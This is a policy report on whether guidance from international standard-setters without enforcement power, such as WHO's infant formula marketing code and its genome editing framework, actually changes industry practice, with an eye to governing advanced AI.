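# How International Standard-Setters Without Enforcement Power Have Changed Technology Practice, and What This Means for Advanced AI

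## Five standard-setters and how to tell whether guidance changes practice

An international standard-setter is an organisation that writes technical rules for use in many countries, on matters such as how much pesticide residue food may contain, how to run a drug trial, or how one telephone network passes a call to another. Five of the best known are the World Health Organization (WHO), the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals for Human Use (ICH). Most of what they publish is non-binding guidance, meaning codes, guidelines, recommendations and standards that they cannot legally compel anyone to follow. Lawyers often call this soft law.

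Many companies follow guidance from bodies that cannot enforce it, which makes such guidance relevant to anyone trying to coordinate the developers of advanced AI, a field with no treaty. But a company that follows a guideline may have changed its conduct because of it or may have been doing the same thing all along, and the two look alike from the outside.

### The five bodies

Of the five, only WHO and ITU are UN agencies. Codex is an intergovernmental commission that two UN agencies set up, ISO is a federation of national standards bodies, and ICH is a Swiss association of regulators and industry groups.

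WHO's members are states. Representatives of 61 states signed its *Constitution* in July 1946, and it came into force in April 1948. Member governments meet every year in the World Health Assembly, which can adopt conventions, regulations and recommendations. A convention needs a two-thirds vote, and under Article 19 of the Constitution it binds a member only once that member accepts it. Regulations are limited to a short list of subjects and bind every member that does not opt out in time. The International Health Regulations, which cover reporting and containing outbreaks, are an example. Recommendations are not binding. WHO's staff and the expert groups they convene usually write the drafts.

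Governments founded ITU in 1865 to connect their telegraph lines, and it now has more than 190 member states. Hundreds of companies and universities also pay to take part, and their engineers do much of the drafting in ITU's study groups. ITU calls its standards Recommendations, and they are voluntary unless a country writes them into law. Most purely technical drafts are approved by correspondence if nobody raises a serious objection, while member states decide on drafts with regulatory consequences through a slower procedure. ITU also administers the Radio Regulations, a treaty that allocates the radio spectrum. The treaty is binding, like the International Health Regulations, so its record isn't evidence of what guidance can do.

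The Codex Alimentarius ("food code") is a collection of food standards. WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) established the commission that maintains it, which first met in 1963. Codex Alimentarius' *About Codex* lists 189 members: 188 countries and the European Union. Committees hosted by member governments draft the texts, with advice on risk from scientists convened by FAO and WHO. The commission then adopts the texts by consensus if possible and otherwise by vote. A Codex text becomes mandatory only when a country takes it into its own food law, although World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements have given countries a reason to do so since 1995.

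ISO has one member per country, a standards body such as the British Standards Institution or the American National Standards Institute. Some members are government departments and others are private associations. Members nominate experts, many from industry, to the technical committees that write the standards. A final draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. ISO sells the standards but leaves it to outside auditors to check whether anyone follows them and to issue certificates, for a fee.

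ICH brings regulators together with the companies they regulate. The drug regulators and industry associations of the EU, Japan and the United States started it in 1990, and it became a non-profit association under Swiss law in October 2015. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026) reports that it had 25 members and 43 observers in June 2026. Experts from both regulators and industry draft the guidelines, which then go through a five-step procedure. Lindström-Gommers, who chaired ICH's Assembly at the time, explains in *ICH Reform* (2016) that members decide by consensus, and that only the regulators may vote on a guideline if consensus fails. Regulators then have a duty, which ICH words as an expectation, to implement the guidelines they have adopted. Industry members have a duty to support compliance, although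 the guidelines themselves do not bind companies.

### Why governments choose soft law

In 2000, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal gave an influential explanation of why governments spend years negotiating rules and then leave them unenforceable. They described international rules along three scales: obligation (whether the rule is legally binding), precision (how exactly it defines the conduct it calls for) and delegation (whether a third party, such as a court, has authority to interpret and apply it). Hard law is binding and precise, and a third party has authority to apply it. Soft law is weaker on at least one scale. Abbott and Snidal argued that states often prefer soft law for good reasons: it is easier to agree on, lets them act while they are still uncertain about the facts, limits their sovereignty less, and makes compromise possible between parties who want different things.

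Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, preferred a narrower definition, in which soft law is soft because it is not binding, however precise it is. That definition suits the five bodies better, since an ISO standard can specify a dimension to a fraction of a millimetre without obliging anyone to follow it. Guzman and Meyer also added reasons why states might choose soft law. One is that when one state retaliates against another, both lose, so a rule with weaker penalties can leave the parties better off even though they break it more often. Another is that today's rule may not suit tomorrow's circumstances. Soft law makes it easier for a state to abandon an outdated rule and pull the others along with it, which matters a good deal in technology.

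If these accounts are right, governments choose soft law both where they expect to need little enforcement and where they could not agree on anything stronger. A good record for soft law may therefore be due as much to the problems governments assigned to it as to the instrument itself.

### Coordination and restraint

*International "Standards" and International Governance* (Abbott 2000) described standards as a means of both coordinating behaviour, as a shared plug shape does, and limiting it, as a cap on emissions does. Small game-theory models with invented payoffs show why this difference matters for a body that cannot enforce anything.

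In this example, two firms, A and B, must each choose between technical standards X and Y. Their products work together only if they choose the same one. In each cell, the first number is firm A's payoff and the second is firm B's.

| | B uses X | B uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses X** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses Y** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

This is a coordination problem because each party wants to do what the other does. Suppose a standard-setter recommends X and each firm expects the other to follow it. If one firm switches to Y on its own, its payoff drops from 3 to 0, so both firms keep to the standard without anyone monitoring or fining them. Guzman and Meyer made the same point about states, arguing that in such cases any way of designating a focal point will produce compliance.

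Real coordination is usually messier. One firm may own patents on X and the other on Y, so they fight hard over which to pick, sometimes for years. Abbott and Snidal also noted that an agreed standard may not hold if some party would gain a lot by moving the whole group to a new one. Still, once the choice is made, a firm that abandons the standard on its own ends up worse off.

Now suppose that to follow the standard, both firms must forgo something profitable, such as misleading advertising or the release of an untested product.

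| | B holds back | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A does not** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 5 by breaking the standard. If B breaks it, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by breaking it. So A does better by breaking the standard whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They end up with 1 each, though each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this the prisoners' dilemma, and this report calls it a restraint problem. Announcing a standard doesn't change the payoffs in the table, so it doesn't alone give either firm a reason to hold back.

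Repetition can help. Suppose the firms face the same choice every year, and each threatens to stop holding back for good once the other cheats. A cheat then gains 2 this year (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later year (1 instead of 3). If *d* is the value today of a payoff of 1 next year, holding back pays when

2 ≤ 2(*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …), which simplifies to *d* ≥ ½.

Firms that care enough about the future can sustain restraint this way, provided each can see what the others are doing. That may be realistic with two firms, but it is much less realistic with fifty, or for conduct inside a laboratory.

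An outside penalty is more dependable. If it lowers the payoff of a firm that breaks the standard by more than 2, holding back becomes the better choice in both columns. The standard-setter cannot impose such a penalty, so someone else has to.

### How guidance reaches a company

Guidance changes practice most directly through national law. A legislature or ministry copies the guidance into a statute or regulation, which inspectors and courts then enforce. But the copy may be weaker than the original, or the country may have few inspectors.

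Guidance often works as a market-access condition, meaning that no law orders a company to follow it, but a gatekeeper makes following it the practical way to sell. A regulator used to safety studies done by the recommended method will take longer to review one done another way, and may reject it, so the company's freedom to do things differently has little practical value.

Customers can set the same kind of condition. A car maker can require a certain certificate from its suppliers without first persuading any government, and the suppliers may require it from their own suppliers. But the customer may want the certificate rather than the conduct behind it. That leaves room for paper adoption, in which an organization formally adopts a standard without changing its daily work to match.

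Technical compatibility needs no gatekeeper. A telephone that cannot connect to the network is useless to its buyer, so the maker follows the network's standard in its own interest, as in the coordination table.

Reputation and liability are less certain. The losses they threaten may never come, so only some companies respond. Campaigners, journalists and investors can compare a company's conduct with a published code and embarrass it, if they can find out what it does and if it has a brand to protect. A judge deciding whether a company took reasonable care may consider what a respected body recommended, even if the recommendation was voluntary, so the company's lawyers may advise it to comply in advance.

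Companies can therefore be under pressure to follow guidance even when its issuer has no enforcement power. When a drug regulator makes a guideline a condition of approval, the regulator is responsible for much of any change that follows. Another standard-setter that copied the guideline's text and drafting procedure could not expect the same result without a similar body to require compliance.

### Why high compliance proves little

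Compliance means conduct that matches the guidance, whatever the reason. The guidance's effect on practice is the difference between what companies did and what they would have done without it. Standard-setters mostly measure compliance, or some step that comes before it.

ICH is an example. *ICH survey shows uptick in guideline implementation* (Eglovitch, 2024) reported that, in a survey ICH had commissioned, adoption of its guidelines had risen since 2019 among members and observers outside the founding group, and companies and regulators showed "good alignment" in their adherence. The European Medicines Agency's *International Council on Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Registration of Pharmaceuticals* cited the same 2024 survey as showing that the EU's authorities implement the guidelines adequately. According to Lindström-Gommers, however, a regulator applying to join ICH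 must already have implemented three of the guidelines, on stability testing, the manufacture of active ingredients and good clinical practice. High adoption of those three among members is therefore partly a result of the admission rule. The survey was also used to check which regulators qualified for election to ICH's Management Committee, which gave them a reason to score well. The findings are useful facts about regulators, but a count of adopted guidelines cannot show what drug companies would have done if ICH had never existed.

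High compliance with treaties may mean that states keep their promises without enforcement, or only that they promise what they were going to do anyway. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, made this general argument with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether budget cuts have hurt music teaching. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras have lost 75 percent of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a rival district that cut nothing. She hears few mistakes in either place and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has missed that orchestras with little time to rehearse choose easier pieces. States similarly choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect to break.

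The board member needed a measure of difficulty. For treaties, Downs and colleagues proposed "depth of cooperation", the extent to which a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Depth concerns what the text demands rather than its effect on practice, but measuring either requires estimating what states would have done without the treaty.

They used a model of two states cutting tariffs to show why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Each state starts with a tariff of 100 percent. As the agreed cut gets larger, the benefit of the treaty rises, but the temptation to cheat rises faster. With an interest rate of 5 percent, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if cheating brings two periods of punishment. Deeper cuts need longer punishment, and even the threat of a permanent return to high tariffs can support a cut of only about 37 percent.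 The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but the enforcement needed to sustain an agreement increases with the restraint it requires.

The historical evidence is suggestive but not decisive. Downs and colleagues pointed out that the 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms froze American and Soviet launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles at about the level the two sides already had or were building. They also cited research finding that the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals required cuts that polluters were ready to make voluntarily. The protocol is an awkward example, since it restricted trade with countries outside it and its requirements grew much stricter after 1990. Their better evidence comes from trade, where the agreement that created the WTO cut barriers more deeply than before and also made retaliation against violators nearly automatic. The arms treaties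 signed around the end of the Cold War are counterexamples, because they made deep cuts with little enforcement. Downs and colleagues gave these less weight because the Soviet system was collapsing at the time. That is reasonable, but it discounts the strongest counterexamples when there are few cases to begin with.

They were arguing against a view that Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, had put forward three years earlier. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes held that states generally tend to comply with their treaties. They were candid that nobody can verify this, and offered it as a working assumption. Bureaucracies follow rules by habit, and recalculating the costs and benefits of every obligation is expensive. States also help to write the treaties they sign, so the terms already reflect their interests. (Downs and colleagues would agree with that last point, and draw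 the opposite lesson from it.)

On this account, states that fall short are seldom defying the rules deliberately. The text may be ambiguous, the state may lack the capacity to do what it promised, or the change may simply take time. If that is right, threats would help little, and clearer rules, technical help and openness about who is doing what would achieve more. But one of their own examples involves deliberate avoidance of a clear rule. International trade rules forbade import quotas, so when American steel makers wanted protection, US trade lawyers arranged for Japanese producers to limit their sales "voluntarily".

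Downs and colleagues answered with the naval treaty the great powers signed in Washington in the early 1920s, whose limits Japan broke systematically and often in secret. Its battleship Yamato was 95 percent heavier than announced. Neither confusion nor lack of capacity explains these violations. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution also fits the Chayes account badly, because its language is clear, its parties had enough time to comply, and states with greater political capacity complied no better than others.

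Both sides were writing about states, and companies may differ. The selection problem probably applies to companies too, and may be worse, because the companies a guideline covers often have employees at the meetings where it is drafted. The Chayes explanation also fits some companies. A small food exporter without a testing laboratory may miss a residue limit through no bad intent, and a training programme will help it more than a fine. The explanation fits a multinational with a large legal department less well. Downs and colleagues conceded that their argument "fizzles" if restraint problems are much rarer than game theorists suppose. So we have to work out which kind of problem each case involves before we can learn much from a compliance rate.

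### What a convincing case needs

Anyone who says that guidance changed an industry should first be able to say what the guidance recommended. Guidance that describes what leading firms already do requires no change from them, though it may require a lot of change from the laggards. If guidance is vague, almost any conduct can count as compliance. Even precise guidance that everyone follows can set the wrong limit. Chayes and Chayes noted that members of the international whaling convention fully complied with its quotas, but the whale population still crashed because the quotas were too high.

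Guidance is said to have been adopted when a government votes for it, a regulator issues a notice or a company puts out a press release, but none of these is a change in practice. Evidence of what companies did has to come from more direct sources, such as inspections, laboratory tests, sales records or the studies they submitted.

The last question, compared with what, is the hardest. Downs and colleagues suggested two rough baselines, the situation when the agreement was signed and a continuation of the earlier trend. These can give opposite answers. If firms were cutting a contaminant by a tenth every year before a guideline appeared and continued at the same rate afterwards, the first baseline shows steady improvement and the second shows no effect. Where possible, it is better to compare against similar firms or countries that the guidance did not reach. A simple before-and-after comparison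 can also miss part of a guideline's effect, because companies that help to draft it know what is coming and may change before it is published.

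## WHO: the 1981 code on marketing infant formula

Infant formula, a powdered or liquid substitute for breast milk, is reasonably safe for families who have clean water, can read the instructions and can afford enough of it. In the 1960s and 1970s, companies promoted it heavily in poor countries, where many families met none of these conditions. Babies got diarrhoea from formula mixed with dirty water, and went hungry when their parents diluted it too much to make a tin last. If a mother started with a free sample, her own milk could dry up by the time the sample ran out.

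### From a boycott to a code

In 1974 the British charity War on Want published *The Baby Killer*, a pamphlet about these sales methods, which included sending saleswomen dressed as nurses into maternity wards. A Swiss group translated it under a title that accused Nestlé, the largest manufacturer, of killing babies. Nestlé sued for libel and won, but the judge told the company to change its advertising, and the trial made the issue famous. American campaigners began a boycott of Nestlé's products in 1977.

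IBFAN's *What Is The International Code*, an introduction by a network of groups that campaign on baby food, dates governments' involvement to 1974, when the World Health Assembly urged member states to review how companies promoted baby foods and to legislate where necessary. In 1979 WHO convened a meeting of about 150 people from governments, campaign groups, universities and the industry. *Violations of the International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes* (Lutter, Hernández-Cordero and colleagues, 2022) reports that the meeting called on WHO and UNICEF to develop a marketing code.

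WHO could have issued the code as a binding regulation, though it was debatable whether baby milk fell under any of the few subjects on which it may do so. The nearest was the advertising and labelling of "biological, pharmaceutical and similar products". WHO's Executive Board chose a recommendation instead, reasoning that one with unanimous support would carry more moral weight than a regulation that some states rejected. In May 1981 the Assembly fell just short of unanimity, adopting the International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes by 118 votes to 1, with Argentina, Japan and South Korea abstaining. The United States voted against it, objecting to the limits on advertising.

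The Code allows companies to sell formula but forbids nearly every way of promoting it. Companies may not advertise it to the public, give mothers free samples or presents, offer discounts in shops, or have marketing staff approach pregnant women and mothers. They may not promote it in clinics or offer health workers gifts to recommend it, and may give them only scientific and factual information. Labels must state that breastfeeding is superior and must not idealise formula with pictures or text. The same rules apply to bottles and teats.

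The code's provisions are fairly precise, and they are demanding. Promotion is a restraint problem, since a company that stops advertising loses customers to any rival that continues.

### What companies do

Campaigners boycotting Nestlé could threaten its sales, a penalty WHO could not impose, and the Code gave them a standard to hold the company to. They called off the boycott in 1984, when Nestlé agreed to apply the Code in developing countries, but resumed it in 1988, accusing the company of still supplying hospitals with free formula.

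The most systematic recent evidence on the whole industry is ATNI's *BMS Marketing Index 2024* (2024). The Access to Nutrition Initiative (ATNI), a non-profit that rates food companies, assessed 18 makers of breast-milk substitutes (BMS) that together account for about 76% of world sales. None complied fully with the Code. The Dutch dairy company FrieslandCampina scored highest, at 37%, and eight companies scored zero.

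Half of a company's score depends on its written policies and management systems, and half on its marketing in up to five countries: China, Germany, Indonesia, the United States and Viet Nam. ATNI searched websites, social media and online shops for eight weeks in 2023, checked six months of advertising in traditional media, and examined the labels of recently launched products. It then converted the number of violations in each country into a score.

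| Violations found in a country | Score for that country |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1–10 | 66% |
| 11–20 | 33% |
| More than 20 | 0% |

FrieslandCampina had 69 violations in China, 23 in Viet Nam and 13 in Indonesia. These counts gave it scores of 0%, 0% and 33%, an average of 11%. Its policies scored 64%. ATNI reported an overall score of 37%, about halfway between 11% and 64%.

These bands are so crude that Danone, which had 148 violations in Indonesia, could have eliminated 127 of them without raising its score. The raw count also favours companies that sell little. Hain Celestial, a small seller in the United States, scored 66% for practice because ATNI found only five violations, although these were five labels with an average of ten breaches each. The count is not a compliance rate either, because ATNI was looking for promotions and almost any promotion breaks the Code.

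ATNI changed its method after the previous index, in 2021, so the fall in Danone's score since then doesn't show whether its marketing got worse. NutraIngredients' *Danone tops responsible marketing list* reported that Danone scored 68% in 2021, up from 46% in 2018. Its two component scores for 2024 average about 23%. In 2021 ATNI rated nine companies in two countries, Mexico and the Philippines, and combined formula with other baby foods. It also used a normalised score for violations, where it now uses the raw count. The earlier rise is doubtful too, since the 2018 figure came from studies in Nigeria and Thailand. Kraft Heinz went from zero to 38% between those two editions partly because it gave ATNI its marketing charter for the first time.

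A more useful comparison is within the 2024 index, where companies with relatively good policies tended to do worse in the country studies. FrieslandCampina, for example, scored 64% on policy and 11% in the country studies. This is partly because companies with policies are often large and sell in several countries, so a crude count of violations makes them look worse. Still, when a company has a detailed policy and ATNI finds dozens of violations in a single market, it is reasonable to suspect that the company has adopted the policy only on paper.

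ATNI's country studies left out clinics and hospitals, where the most notorious practices of the 1970s took place. Lutter and colleagues combined surveys from eight countries, made between 2016 and 2020, that included them. Of 3,124 mothers, 64% had seen or heard a promotion in the previous six months, mostly outside health facilities, and 7% had received a free sample of baby milk. About a fifth of the 862 health workers had been in contact with a company representative at work, ranging from 2% in Nigeria to 53% in Panama. According to a report by WHO, UNICEF and the advertising firm M&C Saatchi, covered by Taipei Times (2022), companies offered health workers gifts, research funding and commission on sales. Free samples and inducements were therefore still in use four decades after the Code was adopted, but without comparable surveys from the 1970s, we can't tell how much rarer they have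 become.

*Global evidence of persistent violations of the International Code* (Becker, Zambrano and colleagues, 2022) found 153 studies documenting violations in at least 95 countries. Of these studies, 96 reported violations involving advertising, 86 labelling, and 77 samples and gifts. The review shows that violations are widespread and varied, but not how common they are, because it included only studies that reported a violation. The number of studies rose from two in the 1980s to 113 since 2010, but Becker and colleagues point out that interest in monitoring grew and the tools for it improved over the same period.

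### Whether national law makes the difference

The Code was meant to be written into national law, and many governments have done so in part. Down To Earth, an Indian magazine, reported that 103 countries had some legal measure in 2011 and 135 a few years later. By 2022, the number was 144 of 194, according to WHO figures cited by ATNI.

WHO scores each country's law from 0 to 100 on how much of the Code it includes. A law that scores 75 or more is "substantially aligned", one that scores at least 50 but less than 75 is "moderately aligned", and one that scores lower has "some provisions". Voluntary agreements with companies count as no legal measure. In 2022 about 32 countries were substantially aligned, 40 were moderately aligned, 71 had some provisions and 50 had no legal measures. The substantially aligned share has grown slowly. The Global Breastfeeding Collective's *Global Breastfeeding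 Scorecard, 2025* (2025) put it at 17% of countries, up from roughly 16% three years earlier.

WHO's latest status report, *Marketing of breast-milk substitutes* (2026), again covers 194 countries and associates stronger laws with higher rates of breastfeeding. *World Breastfeeding Week* (2026), from PMNCH, a maternal and child health partnership that WHO hosts, reports that in countries with substantially aligned laws, an average of 54% of babies are exclusively breastfed, meaning that they receive only breast milk for their first six months. The average is 24% in countries with no legal measures. WHO's *Breastfeeding for a sustainable start in life* (2026) shows a similar pattern in the Western Pacific, where rates above 50% are generally more common in the eight countries with substantially aligned laws and the three with moderately aligned laws than in the seven with some provisions and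 the ten with none.

The 30-point gap does not measure the effect of the laws. Countries without such laws include the United States, where more families can afford formula and many mothers return to work within weeks. Governments that pass strict marketing laws may also train breastfeeding counsellors, reform maternity wards and pay for maternity leave. PMNCH reports that each of these measures is associated with a rise of 45% or more in exclusive breastfeeding. Breastfeeding rates may also affect whether the laws pass, since a ban is easier to pass where most mothers breastfeed and formula companies have little business to defend.

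Breastfeeding rates are also a poor guide to what companies do. Devex reported that breastfeeding had increased worldwide over two decades in which sales of formula milk more than doubled. Both can rise because much of the growth in sales is in milks for older children. Growing-up milks, for children aged one to three, now make up almost 40% of sales, and toddlers who drink them do not affect the rate of exclusive breastfeeding.

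WHO's scores also measure only the text of a law, not its enforcement. Ethiopia banned the advertising of infant formula in 2016. Three years later, Laillou, Gerba and colleagues surveyed the largest health facilities in Addis Ababa for *Is the legal framework by itself enough for successful WHO code implementation?* (2020). Of the 110 mothers they interviewed, 41% had seen advertising for breast-milk substitutes in the previous six months, mostly on television. Every infant formula label they checked broke the rules. Yet inspectors had reported no breaches, and their checklists contained no specific items on marketing. The law also had gaps, with weaker restrictions on milks for older babies. But none of the mothers had received a free sample or a gift, which may be because of the law or because companies may never have handed out many samples there.

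A better test would track marketing or sales in one country before and after it passed a law, and compare them with those in a similar country that did not. Lutter and colleagues made a weaker comparison, of marketing across their eight countries. They combined reports from mothers and health workers with checks of shops and labels into one violation score per country, and plotted it against WHO's score for the country's law. Countries with stronger laws generally had lower violation scores. In the Philippines, which had the highest legal score (85), they found no promotions in shops. Chile had the lowest (29), and 87% of mothers there had seen or heard a promotion.

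The relationship is what one would expect if laws worked, but the evidence is weak. With only eight countries, the relationship was not statistically significant. The legal scores date from 2022, after the surveys, so they may reflect laws that a country did not yet have when it was surveyed. The surveys in Nigeria and the Philippines, which both found little visible promotion, also used a shortened questionnaire.

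ATNI's data also let us compare products that the same companies sell in the same countries. National laws usually restrict formula for young babies most tightly and often do not restrict growing-up milks. If the laws reduce advertising, companies should advertise growing-up milks much more. Here are the advertisements and promotions that ATNI counted in 2023, excluding labels. Follow-up formula is for babies from six to twelve months, and "brand only" means that the advertisement named no particular product.

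| Country | Infant formula | Follow-up formula | Growing-up milk | Brand only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 10 | 66 | 348 | 33 |
| Germany | 0 | 6 | 3 | 52 |
| Indonesia | 12 | 3 | 275 | 123 |
| United States | 9 | 0 | 2 | 36 |
| Viet Nam | 11 | 5 | 105 | 19 |
| **Total** | **42** | **80** | **733** | **263** |

Growing-up milks had 17 times as many promotions as infant formula, far more than their share of sales would explain. ATNI found no advertisements for infant formula on television, on radio or in print. It saw this pattern as a sign that stricter regulation of products for younger age groups works, which seems plausible for Indonesia and Viet Nam.

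The American figures complicate this reading, because ATNI found only nine promotions for infant formula there too, although the United States has no law that implements the Code. Company policy may explain some of the restraint. Nestlé and FrieslandCampina, for instance, now apply their marketing policies to formula for the youngest babies in every country. That would still be an effect of the Code, but one that came through the companies' reputations. The brand advertisements also complicate this reading, because new parents see them too, and a familiar name on a tin of toddler milk helps sell the infant formula next to it.

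### The dispute over what the Code covers

Formula companies generally tell critics that they obey the law wherever they sell, and that the Code is a recommendation to governments. They have a point about its legal status. Some also welcome scrutiny. The head of Danone's specialised nutrition business told NutraIngredients that external monitoring improves marketing practices across the industry.

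The companies also dispute how far the Code extends. The 1981 text covers products marketed as a replacement for breast milk, and manufacturers maintain that a milk for two-year-olds is not such a product. In 2016 WHO issued guidance that counts any milk marketed for children under three as a breast-milk substitute. The Assembly "welcomed" this guidance without formally adopting it, so companies can argue that the wider scope was never agreed. Nestlé's policy, for example, covers formula for babies up to six months in all countries, apart from special medical products, but covers formula for babies aged six to twelve months only in some countries.

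Critics reply that the Code addresses companies directly. Under Article 11, manufacturers should hold themselves responsible for monitoring their marketing and making sure it conforms to the Code, whatever governments do. On the Code's scope, critics argue that companies developed growing-up milks, with nearly the same packaging as infant formula, partly to get around the Code. Becker and colleagues cite several studies in which parents mistook advertisements or labels for older children's milks for those of infant formula. In Laos, a coffee creamer carried the same picture of a mother and baby bear as a milk for older babies, and some parents thought infants could drink the creamer.

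The confusion is well documented, but that doesn't prove companies intended it, and rising incomes would have created some market for growing-up milks anyway. The dispute over these milks also accounts for only some of the violations. Of the 1,614 violations in ATNI's 2024 index, 893 concerned growing-up milks. Of the other 721, 261 concerned infant formula itself, mostly on labels. Chayes and Chayes attributed much non-compliance to ambiguous rules, but nobody disputes that the Code applies to infant formula labels.

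Around the Code's fortieth anniversary, WHO, UNICEF and others asked manufacturers to commit to full compliance by 2030. Seventeen companies responded, but most of them did not make the commitment.

### Marketing online

Governments wrote the Code when companies promoted formula through posters, magazines and hospital visits. In ATNI's 2024 count, 61% of violations were online, in social media posts, baby clubs, sponsored parenting sites and shop discounts. An influencer's post may not look like an advertisement, and it can reach mothers in a country whose regulator has no power over the company or the platform. The Global Breastfeeding Collective's *Regulating Digital Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes* estimates that fewer than 20% of countries explicitly prohibit promotion on digital platforms.

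In a 2025 resolution, the World Health Assembly's member states acknowledged that applying the Code online requires national regulation, coordination between government bodies and between countries, and specific legal duties for everyone involved in digital marketing, including influencers. The resolution is itself a recommendation, so those duties will exist only in countries that legislate for them.

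## WHO: the framework on human genome editing

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm cell and then using that embryo or cell to start a pregnancy. The child can pass the change on to later generations, whereas somatic editing, such as editing a patient's blood or liver cells, affects only that patient. CRISPR-Cas9, available since 2012, is a cheap tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, but it sometimes cuts in the wrong place or alters only some of an embryo's cells.

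WHO wanted to stop a trade in heritable editing from starting too soon, whereas the infant formula trade was already large when WHO tried to change it.

### He Jiankui's experiment

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls, Lulu and Nana. He had edited the CCR5 gene in the embryos to make the girls resistant to HIV, which their father carried. Fertility clinics could already prevent infection in such cases by washing the sperm, so the girls bore the risks of editing for little medical benefit. A third edited child was born the following year.

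Scientists at an international summit in Washington had already concluded that it would be "irresponsible" to make heritable changes to the human genome until more was known about the risks (Duhaime-Ross, 2015, *Scientists shouldn't edit the human gene pool, expert panel decides*). There was no penalty for violating this norm, and it did not rule out heritable changes permanently.

WHO's *Human Genome Editing* (2021), the governance framework that came out of the affair, notes that some observers blamed a regulatory vacuum, while others thought existing Chinese rules clearly prohibited the experiment. A 2003 health ministry order, for instance, barred medical staff from using assisted reproduction where it would seriously harm future generations. The Oviedo Convention, a European treaty that 29 countries have ratified, bans heritable changes outright, but China is not a party.

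WHO had no guidance of its own on the subject, so the case tested a norm that scientists had set for themselves. Nearly all of them followed it, but it still failed because a single violation is enough to produce a child with an altered genome. A single violation matters less in infant formula marketing, where one more advertisement adds little to the total.

He made his announcement just before a second summit, in Hong Kong, and scientists widely condemned him. The summit's organisers said the risks were still too great for clinical trials. But they also said it was time to define a "responsible translational pathway" towards such trials, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, so the norm remained provisional. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted He and two others of practising medicine without a licence, and sentenced He to three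 years in prison. He has since been released and says the twins are healthy, but the Genetic Literacy Project's *Gene editing embryos* (2025) notes that he declined to answer more detailed questions about them.

### What WHO asked for

WHO set up a committee of 18 experts in December 2018. On the committee's advice, the Director-General said in July 2019 that it would be "irresponsible at this time for anyone to proceed" with clinical uses of heritable editing, and called on regulators and ethics authorities not to approve any. This was the clearest guidance WHO gave on the subject, and a regulator could easily tell whether it was complying.

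The governance framework and a set of recommendations followed in July 2021. They have weaker formal standing than the formula code, which governments adopted by vote. According to a WHO summary, the two documents contain the committee's collective views and not necessarily WHO's policies.

The framework sets out values such as caution and fairness, and describes twelve kinds of tool for governing the technology, from legislation to patent licences. Much of the rest consists of questions for governments, including whether they will permit clinical research on heritable editing. It has follow-up questions for either answer, so a country could work through the framework conscientiously and end up allowing the birth of babies with edited genomes.

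The recommendations are more specific, but most are addressed to WHO itself. These are the main things the two documents ask or suggest that others do:

| Group | What the committee asked or suggested |
|---|---|
| Researchers | Get ethics approval and register clinical trials; work only in countries with rules and oversight for genome editing |
| Companies | Do not move work abroad to escape oversight; if they hold patents, consider licences that forbid unethical uses |
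| Journals | Make authors document that they followed the law, ethics guidelines and professional standards |
| Funders | Attach conditions to grants; help to set up a register of laboratory research on embryos |

The committee also wanted a confidential way to report suspicious work. Several American scientists had learned of He's plans before the birth, but none raised a public alarm. WHO recommended a clear reporting system, a transparent process for investigations and protection for people who come forward. WHO would receive the reports, at least at first, and pass each one to whichever regulator, journal, funder or professional society could act on it. It would have no power to investigate a laboratory itself.

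### Evidence of use

WHO launched its registry of genome-editing trials in August 2019. According to WHO's *Human Genome Editing Registry*, the committee regarded failure to register relevant work as a "fundamental violation" of responsible science. But researchers cannot register a trial there. WHO tells users that the registry is a keyword filter on a database of records from other registries, and that it can miss trials whose records don't use the right words.

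*Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* (Borham, Elgarhy et al., 2026) counts 93 studies since 2015, 48 of them since 2021. Their registration is poor evidence that researchers followed WHO's guidance. Leading journals already required trials to be registered, so most of these studies would probably have been registered anyway.

Nearly all of the trials also concern somatic editing. *Inadequate reporting quality of registered genome editing trials* examined 81 trials, of which 57 were for cancers and only one involved human embryos. That one may well be He's, since he registered his experiment in China. He did so only in November 2018, long after the pregnancy had begun, and a journalist found the entry and broke the story. A public registry can therefore help expose an experiment, but only if the experimenter chooses to register it. WHO planned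 a second phase covering laboratory research on embryos, where preparations for a pregnancy might show up earlier, but its registry page still describes this phase as upcoming.

Journals and funders had adopted many of the suggested practices before the committee wrote about them. The framework cites journals that already required compliance with stem-cell research guidelines, and countries that already refused public money for research on human embryos. Its example of restrictive patent licensing is the Broad Institute, an American research centre with important CRISPR patents, which was already withholding licences for clinical use in heritable editing. WHO may still have helped to spread these practices.

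National bans are the most important part of the record, and many are older than the framework. The committee relied on a 2020 survey that found relevant policy documents in 96 countries.

| Position on heritable editing for reproduction | Countries |
|---|---|
| Permitted | 0 |
| Prohibited | 70 |
| Prohibited with exceptions | 5 |
| Indeterminate | 3 |
| No relevant information | 18 |

The framework came out a year later, so it cannot have caused any of these bans. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from spending money to review applications for trials of heritable editing. These trials need the FDA's permission, so the spending restriction works as a ban.

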